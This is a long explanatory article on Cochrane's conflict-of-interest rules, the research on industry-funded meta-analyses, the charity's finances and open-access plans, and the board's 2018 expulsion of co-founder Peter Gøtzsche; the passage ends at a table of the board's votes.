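The next large revision, in 2014, required the first author and more than half of all authors on a review to have no relevant conflict of interest (Farquhar, Hill and colleagues, 2014, *Commercial Sponsorship Policy*). *Cochrane’s plans to update its COI policy* (Tovey, Macbeth and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a compromise. Some people wanted to exclude every author with competing interests. Others replied that Cochrane would then struggle to attract good researchers in some specialties, and that many governments were encouraging researchers to work with industry.

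In 2018 the Governing Board ordered another revision. Critics suspected that Cochrane meant to weaken the policy, and Gøtzsche was by then accusing its leaders of letting commercial influence grow. Tovey and colleagues called the suspicion entirely unfounded and said that relaxing the rules was "unthinkable". The revision did make the rules stricter, although in a survey with nearly 1,000 responses, 61% found the existing limit on authors acceptable and another 15% found it too strict. In *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy Revision Project (2018-2019)*, Foxlee (2019) told the Governing Board that the 50% threshold had been an arbitrary choice and recommended two-thirds, but also reported that the project's own board had failed to agree on the change. Supporters thought a higher threshold would make the reviews more trustworthy. Opponents worried about the extra work for Review Groups,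 and some members feared losing authors who knew the subject. There was more agreement about the last author, who is often the most senior on a medical paper. In the survey, 83% wanted last authors to meet the same standard as first authors (Cochrane, 2019).

The new policy took effect on 14 October 2020. Teams that had already registered a title could continue under the 2014 rules until 1 October 2025, when Cochrane ended that exemption. Cochrane also rewrote the policy in 2025 to make it easier to follow, but kept the rules the same.

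### The rules now in force

No company with a financial interest in the topic, such as one that makes, develops or sells the treatment, may fund or produce a Cochrane review. Under Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* (2025), Cochrane groups may not accept funds from commercial sources with a financial interest in the topic areas the Cochrane Library covers. The Library covers most of health care, so in practice this excludes all drug and device companies. The ban does not cover every business. The 2014 policy gave banks as an example of an exception, and Wiley, which publishes the Library, is a commercial publisher. Governments and non-profit organisations may pay for reviews, but no funder may interfere with a review's design, conduct or publication.

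Employees of drug and device companies cannot be members of Cochrane, sit on its Governing Board or Editorial Board, or work for a Cochrane group.

The author rules, which Macbeth, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content*, set out, are more complicated. A person cannot be an author at all if she works for a company with a financial interest in the topic, or did so in the previous 36 months. The same goes for anyone who owns all or part of such a company, or who personally holds or has applied for a relevant patent. (The 2020 policy counted the 36 months back from the registration of the title, while guidance from Cochrane (2023) counts them back from submission.)

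Looser financial ties are allowed within limits. They include fees for talks or advice, travel expenses, shares, royalties, research funding and payment for testimony in court. There is no minimum amount, so even a train ticket counts. The payment does not have to concern the treatment under review. If a company makes a blood thinner and pays a doctor to speak about diabetes, she has a conflict in any review of that blood thinner, or of a drug that reviewers might compare with it. She must also declare a payment to her university, but it counts as a conflict only if she can access or control the money.

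The first and last authors must have none of these ties, and neither must at least two-thirds of the whole team. Suppose six people want to review a new blood thinner against an older one:

| Ties on a team of six | Authors free of conflicts | Under the 2014 rule | Under the present rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second author gave a paid talk for the new drug's maker, and the fourth advises the older drug's maker | 4 of 6 | Passes | Passes |
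| The same, and the new drug's maker also paid for the fifth author's trip to a conference | 3 of 6 | Fails | Fails |
| Only the last author has a tie, a consultancy for the new drug's maker | 5 of 6 | Passes | Fails |
| The second, third and fourth authors helped run trials that the maker controlled and that qualify for the review | 3 of 6 (all 6 under the 2014 rule) | Passes | Fails |
| Only the third author has a tie, a job with the new drug's maker that ended a year ago | 5 of 6 | Fails | Fails |

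The first team passes because four out of six is exactly two-thirds. A single paid trip makes the second team fail. Its editors must refuse to register the title until the team changes, but once work on a review has begun, a team generally can't fix a breach by changing its authors.

Raising the threshold from a majority to two-thirds changed nothing for a team of six, which needs four authors without conflicts under either rule. Teams of three or four are also unaffected, but a team of five now needs four such authors instead of three. For most teams of ordinary size, the more important changes in 2020 were the stricter rule for last authors and the decision to count work on company-controlled trials as a conflict. The threshold limits the share of conflicted authors, not their number. If the second team recruited three more people without conflicts before registering, it would pass with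 six out of nine while keeping the same three conflicted authors.

Editors face a stricter standard than authors. New editors and staff must have no relevant financial conflicts, and those already in their roles in 2020 had five years to end theirs. Peer reviewers must have no direct financial interest in any treatment the review compares. Cochrane can reject or withdraw a review that breaks the rules, and it treats deliberately failing to declare a conflict as scientific misconduct.

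### What company money does to conclusions

Cochrane has reviewed the many studies that compare company-funded trials with other trials. The review, by Lundh, Lexchin and three colleagues, was last updated in 2017. It included 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. When Karla Soares-Weiser, then Cochrane's editor in chief, announced the stricter policy, she cited the review as evidence that sponsored studies disproportionately favour the sponsor's products. An earlier version covered 48 papers. It found, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, that company-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a drug or device worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial.

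Lisa Bero helped to write both Cochrane's 2014 policy and the review, which is part of the evidence for that policy. But earlier reviews that used other methods had reached similar results. A harder problem is that companies may sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the difference would come from the drugs rather than the sponsor.

One way around this is to compare reviews of the same drugs, as Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche did in *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses* (*BMJ*, 2006). Of the 1,596 Cochrane reviews in the Library in early 2003, 175 used meta-analysis to compare two drugs. For 24 of these, they found a meta-analysis in an ordinary journal that covered the same drugs and disease and had appeared within two years of the Cochrane review. Drug companies had supported eight of the journal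 papers, seven had non-profit support or none, and nine did not declare their support.

Seven of the eight company-supported papers reached a conclusion about the drug, and all seven recommended it without reservation. None of the matching Cochrane reviews recommended the drug without reservation, although the estimated effects were similar on average. Six of the eight Cochrane reviews expressed doubts about the quality or relevance of the trials or their findings. Seven mentioned that the new drug cost more, which none of the company-supported papers treated as a problem.

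In one pair of reviews, both teams pooled the same two trials, which compared enoxaparin, a drug against blood clots, with an older drug in 7,081 patients. The Cochrane authors noted that the older drug was cheaper and asked for trials with longer follow-up. The company-supported authors cited an economic study to show that enoxaparin lowered the total cost of care. In another pair, on the painkiller celecoxib, only the Cochrane authors warned that its early advantage in preventing stomach ulcers might not last a year, which mattered because people with rheumatoid arthritis take such drugs for a long time.

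The paired papers may have differed in more than the wording of their conclusions. Their results were similar on average, but the results of individual pairs differed by more than chance would explain. In a pair on the antidepressant paroxetine, the company-supported paper left out 12 trials that met its own criteria and included 20 that existed only as data in the company's files. Average agreement across a handful of pairs could therefore hide some biased choices of trials.

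The result also calls for caution because eight pairs is a very small sample and Jørgensen and colleagues knew which review was which as they assessed them. Two of the three worked at the Nordic Cochrane Centre, whose director, Gøtzsche, had argued for the ban in Barcelona. They disclosed this and published details of each pair so that readers could judge the comparison. They also found that the journal papers with undeclared, non-profit or no support were about as cautious as their Cochrane counterparts. This makes it more likely that company support, and not only Cochrane's methods, contributed to the gap.

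Later evidence is mixed but mostly supports the same conclusion. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, a follow-up by the same team that matched the drugs less closely, found that 40% of company-supported meta-analyses recommended the new drug without reservation, against 22% of the others, though the difference could have been due to chance. *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* found that meta-analyses were more likely to favour a treatment when a company with an interest in it had sponsored the study or paid its authors. This second study is more relevant to Cochrane's author rules because it covers personal payments as well as sponsorship, which Cochrane already refuses. But none of these studies tests whether a team with one conflicted author in three reaches different conclusions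 from a team with none.

### Whether people followed the rules

For most of this history, enforcement depended on the Review Groups, which checked their own authors' declarations. In its 2014 policy, Cochrane promised an audit within six months. In 2018 Tovey and colleagues reported that audits had found some groups applying the rules less rigorously than others, and that declarations in the published reviews sometimes differed significantly from those in Cochrane's own records. Foxlee confirmed the following year that some groups had been less careful than others. Neither gives the number of breaches, so it is hard to tell whether the audits found a few careless editors or a widespread failure.

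A separate check of the rule for authors who are also editors produced worse results. In the first six issues of 2019, 133 of the 260 reviews had at least one author who was also an editor of the Review Group responsible for the review. Cochrane allowed this if the author declared the role and confirmed having no part in the editing, but only five of the 133 reviews had a proper declaration. The missing declarations concerned editorial roles, not company money, and they don't prove that anyone edited their own work. But they show that a rule can go almost entirely unfollowed when the people who should enforce it are often the ones it applies to.

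Cochrane responded by making responsibilities more explicit. Under the 2020 policy, authors update their declarations every year until publication, and Cochrane's central editorial staff must audit compliance every three years. Cochrane also promised to appoint a research integrity editor with expertise in conflicts of interest. The Central Editorial Service now makes it easier to apply one standard, but Cochrane still relies on authors to make truthful declarations.

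Outside databases are also an unreliable check on who funds Cochrane reviews. Scopus, a large commercial index of research papers, lists Pfizer as a funder of 117 Cochrane reviews and GlaxoSmithKline of 87. *Analysis of Cochrane systematic reviews* reports that the original documents do not list these companies as funders, and describes the Scopus entries as a suspected error. Scopus may have taken the names from authors' declarations of interest.

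### Where the rules stop

#### Conflicted minorities

Some critics want no one with company ties on any Cochrane team. *Moral entrepreneurship, the power‐knowledge nexus, and the Cochrane “crisis”*, an article broadly unsympathetic to these critics, concedes that the older policy had a "contestable grey zone", since researchers who had run company-sponsored trials could write reviews if they declared it. Cochrane narrowed that zone in 2020. A researcher who helped run a company-controlled trial can no longer be first or last author of a review that could include the trial, and she counts towards the third of authors who may have conflicts. If the company only supplied money or drugs and the researchers kept full control, she can still lead the review. In either case, she cannot set the review's criteria for including studies, extract data from her own trial or judge its quality.

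Cochrane defends allowing a minority of authors to have conflicts mainly on practical grounds, since in a small specialty nearly everyone who knows the subject may have taken a company's money at some point. The Governing Board accepts that this is a compromise. In 2019 it said it hoped to free Cochrane reviews completely from commercial influence as soon as possible (Soares-Weiser, 2019, *Cochrane announces a new, more rigorous “conflict of interest” policy*), but the 2025 rewrite left the two-thirds rule unchanged. If Jørgensen and colleagues are right that company influence shows mainly in how authors word their conclusions, keeping the first and last authors free of conflicts is probably the most useful part of the rule, because they usually have the most say over the text.

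#### Beliefs and careers

An author can also have a stake in a treatment without taking any company's money, because she may have defended it in public for years or built a career on it. Cochrane asks authors to declare such interests but does not exclude anyone for them. Soares-Weiser explains that there was no empirical evidence that these interests influence research results, and that accusations of this kind can be unfair. A year earlier, Tovey and colleagues had written that they knew of author teams whose non-financial interests had stopped them from approaching the question neutrally. The two statements are compatible, since a few cases known to editors are not a study. Together they suggest that Cochrane saw a real problem but could not measure it.

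Jørgensen and colleagues found two teams without company support that had reviewed the same trials of drugs to prevent stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. The Cochrane team strongly supported warfarin for patients at average or higher risk, and the other team strongly favoured antiplatelet drugs, because they weighed the benefits and harms differently. A ban on authors with conflicts of interest could not have settled that disagreement. Tovey and colleagues prefer teams that mix specialists with people who know review methods. They would be more sceptical of a review written entirely by specialists who had published widely on the treatment, but they also worry that a team with no specialists might miss something important to patients.

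Cochrane's rule on private practice is harder to defend. A surgeon who earns most of her income from one operation has a strong financial interest in it, but the money comes from patients, not a company. Cochrane requires her to declare that interest and normally lets her take part in a review of the operation. Editors are supposed to consult Cochrane's Conflict of Interest Panel if a large part of an author's income seems to depend on the treatment under review.

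#### Foundations with a position

In 2016 Cochrane accepted a grant from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and critics objected. The ban on commercial money did not apply because the foundation is a charity. But the foundation pays for vaccination programmes and other health work around the world, so it has a reason to want favourable evidence on them. The policy in force at the time gave critics some support, because it defined an appropriate funder of a review as one with "no commercial or vested interest" in its findings. It had no similar test for a non-profit funding Cochrane as a whole.

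Cochrane's rules protected the reviews from such a funder mainly by forbidding it to interfere with or delay them. The 2020 policy went a little further. It describes an unnamed, prominent foundation with a well-known position on a treatment that pays for a review of it. Editors who see a risk of undue influence in such a case are told to refer it to the Conflict of Interest Panel and the editor in chief. Macbeth and colleagues say it is not possible to write specific rules for these cases. They do refuse to count an organisation as non-profit if a commercial healthcare organisation provides and controls all its funding, and give as an example the Foundation for a Smokefree World, which a tobacco company set up.

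Deciding case by case is reasonable for a single review, which editors can reassign or decline. It is less convincing for a large grant to Cochrane itself, because the people deciding whether the funder is acceptable may need the money. But banning every funder with an opinion would be unworkable, since it would exclude most health charities and probably governments too.

#### Trials that companies paid for

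Even a review team with no conflicts of interest depends on the trials available to it. *The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests* reports that about two-thirds of drug trials have company funding. If a company chose a weak comparison drug or left a trial with unwelcome results unpublished, Cochrane's authors may carry the bias into their pooled estimate, and readers may trust that estimate more because it comes from Cochrane.

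Cochrane does not exclude trials funded by drug companies, and could hardly review most drugs if it did. Since 2012 it has required review authors to report who funded each included trial and what conflicts of interest the trial's authors had. According to *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials*, 30% of the Cochrane reviews in one 2010 sample reported trial funding. By 2016–2018 the share was 84%, compared with 15% of meta-analyses published elsewhere. The share of Cochrane reviews reporting trial authors' ties to companies rose from 7% to 44%. Readers can now usually see whether a company paid for a trial, but they still have to decide how much that should lower their confidence in it.

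Refusing company money can also make evidence harder to get. In the pair of reviews on inhaled asthma drugs that Jørgensen and colleagues examined, the company-supported authors had data on individual patients. The Cochrane authors asked the researchers who wrote the trial reports for further data, but every request failed. They did not even know that several of the trials had measured cortisol, a hormone that can reveal side effects.

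## What does Cochrane live on?

Cochrane refuses money from drug and device companies, so its reviews depend on three other sources of support. The charity in London earns most of its income by selling access to the Cochrane Library. Universities, hospitals and public funders pay for the groups that support authors. Authors and referees give a great deal of unpaid time. The charity's accounts cover only its own income, which is probably the smallest of the three.

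### Money and time outside the accounts

Cochrane's groups get support from their host institutions, and most of their other money comes from government health and research departments and from charities. Some also earn a little from training courses. In its 2024 accounts, Cochrane puts all this at £10–15 million a year worldwide, but leaves it out of its figures because the charity has no access to the money.

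That estimate is probably out of date. It relies on what groups reported in the past, and Cochrane's *Trustees’ Report for the year ended 31st December 2023* gives the same range even though the main British funder stopped paying for the UK Review Groups in March 2023.

The value of unpaid time is even less certain. The trustees say it is impossible to calculate accurately, but that the work would cost "tens of millions" of pounds a year at commercial rates. They show no calculation for this estimate, and they used almost the same words in the 2020 accounts.

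A rough check suggests that the low end is plausible. Suppose the total is £20 million and a day's work costs £500. That is 40,000 days, or about 100 for each of the 410 reviews and updates that Cochrane published in 2023. With five authors per review, each would work about four working weeks, which is believable for a project that often lasts two years. Some of the time also goes to other tasks, such as sorting research records, which more than 32,000 people had helped to do through Cochrane Crowd, the charity's website for volunteers, by the end of 2023.

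On these figures, the charity's own spending is about a quarter of the resources behind Cochrane's work. Some resources may be counted twice, because the estimate for groups could include an editor's university salary while the estimate for volunteers includes the same editor's hours.

### The charity's own income

In 2024 the charity received £10.52 million. Its treasurer, Nigel Jones, gave members this breakdown at Cochrane's *Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025):

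| Source of income in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties from the Cochrane Library | £7,045,000 | 67% |
| Conferences | £1,199,000 | 11% |
| Other publications income | £653,000 | 6% |
| Other products, such as software and online courses | £559,000 | 5% |
| Cochrane Response, which produces urgent reviews on commission | £514,000 | 5% |
| Bank interest and other income | £399,000 | 4% |
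| Fundraising, mostly grants | £151,000 | 1% |

The royalties come from Wiley, the commercial publisher of the Library. In 2024 Wiley sold £11.73 million worth of licences and paid Cochrane about 60% of that.

Cochrane has tried to depend less on publishing, with little success so far. Its trustees put publishing income at about 90% of normal turnover in 2020, excluding conferences. Without conferences, publishing supplied 84% of income in 2023 and 83% in 2024. The trustees give lower figures for those years, nearly 80% and roughly 70%, but these appear to include conference income. Conferences leave little to spend on reviews, and in 2024 they cost £1.27 million, slightly more than they brought in.

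Income from Cochrane's other products is small but growing. Cochrane began selling its review software, RevMan, to outsiders in 2023, and subscriptions rose by 69% the next year. Subscription income from its online courses fell by 10%. Altogether, income from these products rose by only £54,000.

Wiley has also started to license the reviews to companies that make AI tools for doctors. *Wiley and Abridge Partner to Bring the Evidence that Informs Clinical Guidelines*, a Wiley and Abridge press release, announces one such agreement. Another is with OpenEvidence, which is free for verified physicians and carries pharmaceutical advertising, according to R&D World's *Wiley moves deeper into clinical AI with OpenEvidence content licensing pact*. If Cochrane earns royalties on that deal, part of its income will come indirectly from drug companies' advertising budgets. That would show how hard it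 is to keep an industry's money out entirely, although the arrangement isn't sponsorship and gives no drug company a say in a review.

The charity spent £10.6 million in 2024, nearly two-thirds of it on staff and self-employed contractors. It had 89 employees on average, up from about 79 the year before. They edit and publish reviews, promote the results, develop methods, maintain software and organise conferences. Expanding the Central Editorial Service added about £254,000 to the year's costs.

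### Five years of income and spending

Cochrane's income fell from £12.83 million in 2020 to £7.69 million in 2021, according to the *Financial history* published by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Income then rose to £8.90 million in 2022, £9.74 million in 2023 and £10.52 million in 2024.

The peak in 2020 came from a new contract with Wiley. After a competitive tender, Cochrane chose Wiley to publish the Library for ten years from January 2021. In its 2020 accounts, Cochrane mentions "commercial enhancements" related to the contract, which helped raise other publications income from £1.07 million to £5.52 million in a single year. Cochrane's share of Library sales was about 63% in 2019 and 64% in 2020, but has been 60% since 2022. Cochrane may have accepted a lower share in return for money up front.

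Royalties have grown more steadily than total income, but they have nearly stopped growing. They rose by 9% in 2020, 2% in 2023 and 1% in 2024. From 2022 to 2024 they rose by about 3%, well below British inflation. Over the same period the charity's spending rose by 34%, partly because it had started holding conferences again. Its operating surplus of £1.01 million in 2022 shrank to £337,000 in 2023 and became a small deficit in 2024 (£128,000 after exchange-rate losses).

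In June 2026, the latest accounts on the commission's list were still those for 2024. The Governing Board had reviewed a draft of the 2025 accounts that April, according to Cochrane's *Governing Board update April 2026* (2026). At the 2025 annual meeting, Jones listed the charity's financial challenges as editorial costs, the need for other income and a sustainable cost base, and the impact of AI.

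### What the reserves are for

At the end of 2024 Cochrane had reserves of £9.8 million, almost all in cash. About £4.8 million was free to cover day-to-day risks such as a late payment or a bad year, enough to pay for five and a half months of normal operations. The trustees want at least £2.6 million for this purpose. Another £1.8 million was for projects that might modernise the charity or bring in new income.

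The remaining £3 million, apart from a small sum that donors had restricted to particular uses, is a Continuity Fund. Cochrane set this money aside in case it makes its reviews free and loses much of its publishing income. The fund equals about five months of Library royalties, which could give the charity time to cut costs or find other funders.

Much of the reserves also came from one good year, 2020, when Cochrane had a surplus of £3.78 million, equal to more than a third of what it holds now. Over the next four years combined, the charity spent slightly more than it received.

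### Why the newest reviews are not free everywhere

In 2013 Cochrane's members adopted a strategy to 2020 that promised immediate open access to every review, old or new. Cochrane missed that target. By the 2020 accounts, its trustees were calling immediate open access a long-term ambition that they would carry out only once they were confident it would not undermine the charity's finances.

Cochrane gets its income from the same readers it wants to help. A hospital buys a licence so that its staff can read new reviews. If everyone could read them free on the day of publication, the hospital would have less reason to renew. Wiley, the publisher, would then sell fewer licences and pay lower royalties, leaving Cochrane with less money to edit the next reviews. Some customers would probably stay for the Cochrane Library's register of trials and its short summaries for clinicians, so the income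 wouldn't disappear. But if royalties fell by half, the loss would use up the Continuity Fund in about ten months.

Many journals make papers free to read by charging authors instead. To replace its 2024 royalties this way, Cochrane would have to charge about £25,000 for each of the 280 reviews and updates it published that year, or £17,000 at its higher 2023 output. Few unpaid authors could afford that, and those in poorer countries would find it hardest. Cochrane rejects author fees as inequitable.

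In January 2024 the Governing Board agreed on a roadmap that keeps subscriptions but extends free reading, mainly through national licences. Under these, a government or other national body pays for access and everyone in the country can read the Library free. Cochrane also gives free access to more than 100 low- and middle-income countries. It says these arrangements already give more than 3 billion people immediate access. Everyone else can read a review free 12 months after publication, or sooner through a subscribing institution. Protocols and editorials were due to become free in 2025, and plain-language summaries were already free.

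A good objection to this plan is that more than half of the world's population still has no guaranteed immediate access. A patient or an independent journalist in a country without a national licence can read the summary of a new review, but may have to wait a year to check how it reached its conclusion. The wait matters most for urgent topics, though Cochrane has made exceptions for some, such as COVID-19.

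Taxpayers may also fund the trials, the group that supported the authors and the university that employs them, and then pay again for a national licence. Grants to groups don't cover Cochrane's central editors or the Library, so Cochrane could defend charging for licences on that basis, but Wiley keeps about 40% of what they bring in.

National licences also carry a financial risk, because one budget cut could end a whole country's payment to Cochrane and immediate access for everyone there. If dozens of hospitals and universities each decided whether to subscribe instead, some would renew even in a bad year.

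The main argument for keeping subscriptions is independence. A single foundation that replaced the royalties would supply two-thirds of the charity's income and could do great damage by leaving. Thousands of subscribing institutions, or even a few dozen governments, would each have much less power over what a review concludes. That seems a good reason to accept a 12-month delay for now, but the roadmap falls well short of what Cochrane promised in 2013.

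### Why Wiley might leave early

Many institutions pay for the Library, but their money reaches Cochrane through one company, Wiley. The contract should last until the end of 2030, but the trustees warn that Wiley could end it early if Cochrane cannot keep up "a strong and steady pipeline of published reviews". They don't say how many reviews that would require.

The warning reflects a real risk, because Cochrane's output has been unsteady. It published 343 new and updated reviews in 2022, 410 in 2023 and 280 in 2024. The trustees credited the rise in 2023 to the successful transfer of editing to the Central Editorial Service. A year later they blamed the fall mainly on the heavy workload the same transfer had created for the service. Both explanations may be partly true, since the service could have first published reviews that were nearly finished and then faced a growing queue.

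Another worry is that new submissions fell by 27%, from 645 protocols, reviews and updates in 2023 to 468 in 2024. The service made 451 final decisions in 2024, fewer than the submissions it received, so the queue probably didn't shrink much. Faster editing would help in the short term, but eventually there would be too few reviews to edit. The trustees hope to reach a sustainable level of output within two years.

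Cochrane has little direct control over that output. It uses its royalties to pay for editors and software, but not normally to pay authors, even though the contract depends on their work. If authors turn to other journals, Cochrane could lose royalties and have to cut its editorial staff, which would slow the remaining reviews and drive more authors away.

Cochrane might survive an early end to the contract, because it could look for another publisher. But it would have fewer new reviews to offer and might have to accept worse terms. Its free reserves and Continuity Fund together would cover about nine months of spending at the 2024 rate.

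The contract could also affect editorial decisions. Wiley has no say in what a review concludes, but Cochrane now has a financial reason to publish a steady number of reviews. This could speed up editing and make editors less tolerant of abandoned protocols, but it could also tempt them to accept weak reviews or favour quick topics over difficult ones. There is no evidence here that they have done so.

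### What a review costs

The table gives a rough cost per review, based on Cochrane's published figures. It shows each year's spending divided by the number of new and updated reviews published, then the same calculation with the estimated money for groups and £20 million a year for unpaid time added to the spending. £20 million is the lowest amount that fits "tens of millions".

| Costs included | 2023 (410 reviews) | 2024 (280 reviews) | Both years together |
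|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's own spending | £23,000 | £38,000 | £29,000 |
| Charity and groups | £47,000–60,000 | £74,000–91,000 | £58,000–72,000 |
| Charity, groups and unpaid time | £96,000–108,000 | £145,000–163,000 | £116,000–130,000 |

The two-year figures are the most useful, because reviews published in one year reflect work from several earlier years. By these figures, a review costs roughly £60,000–70,000 in money, and well over £100,000 once unpaid time is included. The charity's own cost per review rose by about £15,000 from 2023 to 2024, but only about £3,000 of this came from higher spending, and the rest came from publishing fewer reviews.

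These estimates attribute all of Cochrane's costs to reviews, so they overstate the cost of reviews. The charity also runs conferences, sells software and campaigns for researchers to publish all their trials, while some groups mainly train people or translate and promote existing work. The groups' estimate may also include funding that has since ended. But £20 million could be far too low for unpaid time, in which case the full cost is understated.

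The averages also mix different kinds of work. An update that adds two trials to an old review counts the same as a new review of 40 trials. Protocols don't count, even though Cochrane published 105 of them in 2024 and editors had to work on each one. The figures don't show what one more review would cost, either. It might cost little if an editor had time to spare and a team had already finished its draft. If the team still needed a statistician, or the authors had no time to finish, even £70,000 might not produce another review within the year.

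## Why did Cochrane expel one of its founders in 2018?

On 25 September 2018 Cochrane's Governing Board expelled Peter Gøtzsche, who had helped to found the organisation and had called in Barcelona for a ban on drug companies' money. He was the first member Cochrane had ever expelled. The board accused him of a long pattern of bad behaviour, including a habit of presenting his own opinions as Cochrane's. Gøtzsche said its leaders wanted to remove a critic of the drug industry and of their own commercial plans. Six of the other twelve board members had left by the time he was expelled, four of them in protest.

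### Speaking in Cochrane's name

Gøtzsche had directed the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen since 1993. Centres like his represented Cochrane in a region and used its name and logo, but they ran themselves, and a director could stay as long as he liked. Hilda Bastian, another co-founder, called them "self-governing principalities" in a timeline of the conflict on her blog, Statistically Funny (2018). The timeline is detailed and cites its sources, but Bastian had clashed with Gøtzsche over breast screening and mostly sides against him.

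The first conflict Gøtzsche recalls came in 2001, when he and several colleagues were about to publish a paper in the *BMJ* that criticised the quality of Cochrane reviews. The minutes show that Cochrane's leaders supported the group's freedom to publish and asked only that the paper mention efforts to improve. Later disputes were mostly about the use of Cochrane's name. In January 2014 Gøtzsche wrote in the Danish newspaper *Politiken* that people would be far better off without any psychotropic drugs on the market, and opened the article with his centre's research on antidepressants. The Danish Psychiatry Society asked Cochrane's mental health editors what they thought of his claims. Cochrane's leaders answered that the views were his own, and Gøtzsche agreed to keep his personal opinions separate from his Cochrane role. The board then decided to write a spokesperson policy setting out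 when members speak for Cochrane and when they must make clear that they speak for themselves.

The policy did not end the disputes. In 2015 Gøtzsche wrote in the *BMJ* that he had heard suggestions that Cochrane's editors might be protecting psychiatrists or the drug industry. He apologised after Cochrane warned that it could strip his centre of its Cochrane status. In May 2016 he complained to the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, about its handling of evidence on vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV). He used his centre's letterhead and signed as its director. Cochrane told him that this broke the policy, but admitted that the policy needed to be more explicit, and amended it.

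Gøtzsche and Cochrane's head office also disagreed over money and control. For almost twenty years the centre had housed the team that developed Cochrane's review software. By about 2008 Cochrane was paying nearly half a million dollars a year towards that work, according to Bastian. In 2015 Cochrane's head office took control of the team and its budget. Gøtzsche opposed the change and asked for compensation, without success. The next year he fought a plan by Mark Wilson, Cochrane's chief executive, to make the centres more accountable to head office. He then stood for the Governing Board as an open critic of its strategy and won a seat with the most votes of the 11 candidates. As a trustee, he now helped supervise Wilson, with whom he was in a dispute.

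New complaints about Gøtzsche arrived in early 2018. One doctor objected to a letter he sent on the centre's letterhead. Another raised concerns about his expert evidence in a criminal trial, which he gave in a report that carried Cochrane's motto. Gøtzsche made allegations of his own against a senior manager. According to the board's reply to Cochrane's Iberoamerican members (Cochrane, 2018), its legal advisers said in June that the complaints on both sides raised "serious legal concerns". A majority of the board agreed to have an independent lawyer examine three specific matters.

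### The HPV vaccine review and its critics

Meanwhile, in May 2018, Cochrane published a review of vaccines against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers. The review covered 26 studies and concluded that the vaccines protect against changes in the cervix that can turn into cancer. On 27 July, Lars Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Tom Jefferson published a critique in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine*. According to Chemistry World, they accused the review of "missing nearly half of the eligible trials" and of relying on trials with biased designs and selective reporting.

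The limbic's *Cochrane Collaboration in crisis or just a storm in a teacup* put the number of missing trials at 20. If the review included 26 trials and missed 20, it missed 43% of the 46, which fits "nearly half".

The critics had searched different sources. Jefferson told Chemistry World that his group had spent about four years collecting documents from drug regulators, many of them unpublished, and that he had warned Cochrane in 2016 about missing trials. The group published an index of the trials in January 2018, four months before the review. Bastian notes that the reviewers apparently had not gone through it. That counts against them, since Cochrane wants its reviewers to look for unpublished trials.

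Cochrane's editor in chief, David Tovey, and his deputy, Karla Soares-Weiser, replied on 3 September that the criticisms were "substantially overstated". They accepted that the review needed an update but did not consider it urgent, because they did not expect its conclusion to change. Their staff had asked the critics for a list of the missing trials, but according to Bastian the critics refused to give one.

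How much the missing trials matter depends on their size and what they measured, not only on how many there are. Twenty small trials, or trials that never measured changes in the cervix, might barely change the pooled estimate of benefit. Paul Garner of the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine thought the critics had not assessed this effect and had "just attacked". Gøtzsche replied that the editors had ignored the group's main concern, that the trials under-reported harms. The editors' confidence about the benefits does not resolve that concern, because serious harms from a vaccine are rare and a few missing cases can change the estimate, so missing data could matter more for harms than for benefits.

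Both papers had faults. In October the editors of *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* investigated the critique and called for corrections. Its authors had by then admitted some errors. But in February 2020, Bastian found no formal correction on the critique and no note on the Cochrane review about the problems Cochrane's editors had identified.

Gøtzsche later wrote that Cochrane had expelled him in retaliation for the critique. That is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the board had decided to bring in a lawyer in June, before the critique appeared. Still, the critique probably made things worse. The editor of the group that had published the review complained that Gøtzsche and his co-authors were putting women's lives at risk. According to a notice from Cochrane, the board considered "additional complaints" in September as well as the lawyer's findings, but the notice gave no details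 of those complaints.

### What the lawyer found

In July Gøtzsche received about 400 pages of documents with the case against him. He replied on 30 August with 66 pages, accusing Wilson of bullying and accusing Wilson, his staff and the board's co-chairs of altering minutes. *Cochrane: Collaboration or Cult?* (Healy, 2018) reproduced his summary, which includes a small test of the spokesperson policy. Most of the 21 respondents found the policy hard to interpret, thought it needed rewriting and saw no breach of it in the recent complaints.

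The lawyer's report reached the board about twelve hours before its meeting on 13 September. Maryanne Demasi wrote in *Cochrane – A sinking ship?* that the report came with a warning that there had been too little time to examine everything. Demasi disclosed in the article that she had worked with Gøtzsche at the Nordic centre, but Bastian, who is on the other side of the dispute, also calls the report interim.

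Both sides agree that the lawyer found no proof of Gøtzsche's serious allegations against the managers, but they describe the findings about Gøtzsche himself differently. According to Demasi, the lawyer did not find that Gøtzsche had broken the spokesperson policy or acted improperly as a trustee. A text by critics of the board, quoted by Trip Database (2018), adds that the lawyer did not recommend disciplining him. The board told members that the report "did not exonerate" him.

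These statements can all be true, because a lawyer who finds no breach in three matters has not cleared someone of everything else. Gøtzsche concedes, in the Brownstone Institute's *Cochrane Admitted Guilt for Defamation*, that the lawyer thought at one point that he might have done something wrong. (The title goes well beyond anything in Cochrane's public statements.) But "did not exonerate" was a misleading summary of a report that had found no breach of the policy at the centre of the dispute. To expel him, the board needed other grounds, and it later said it had considered many kinds of behaviour over several years.

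### How the board voted

The board had 13 members, including Gøtzsche. At the meeting in Edinburgh on 13 September he had five minutes to make his case and then had to leave the room. The other twelve talked for more than six hours and took several votes, which accounts of the affair often run together:

| Date | What the board voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Whether he had breached the trustees' code of conduct | 11 | 0 | 1 |
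| 13 September | Whether he should resign as a trustee | A majority | No figure given | No figure given |
| 13 September | Whether to give notice that it would end his membership | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 25 September | Whether to end his membership | 6 | 0 | 0 |

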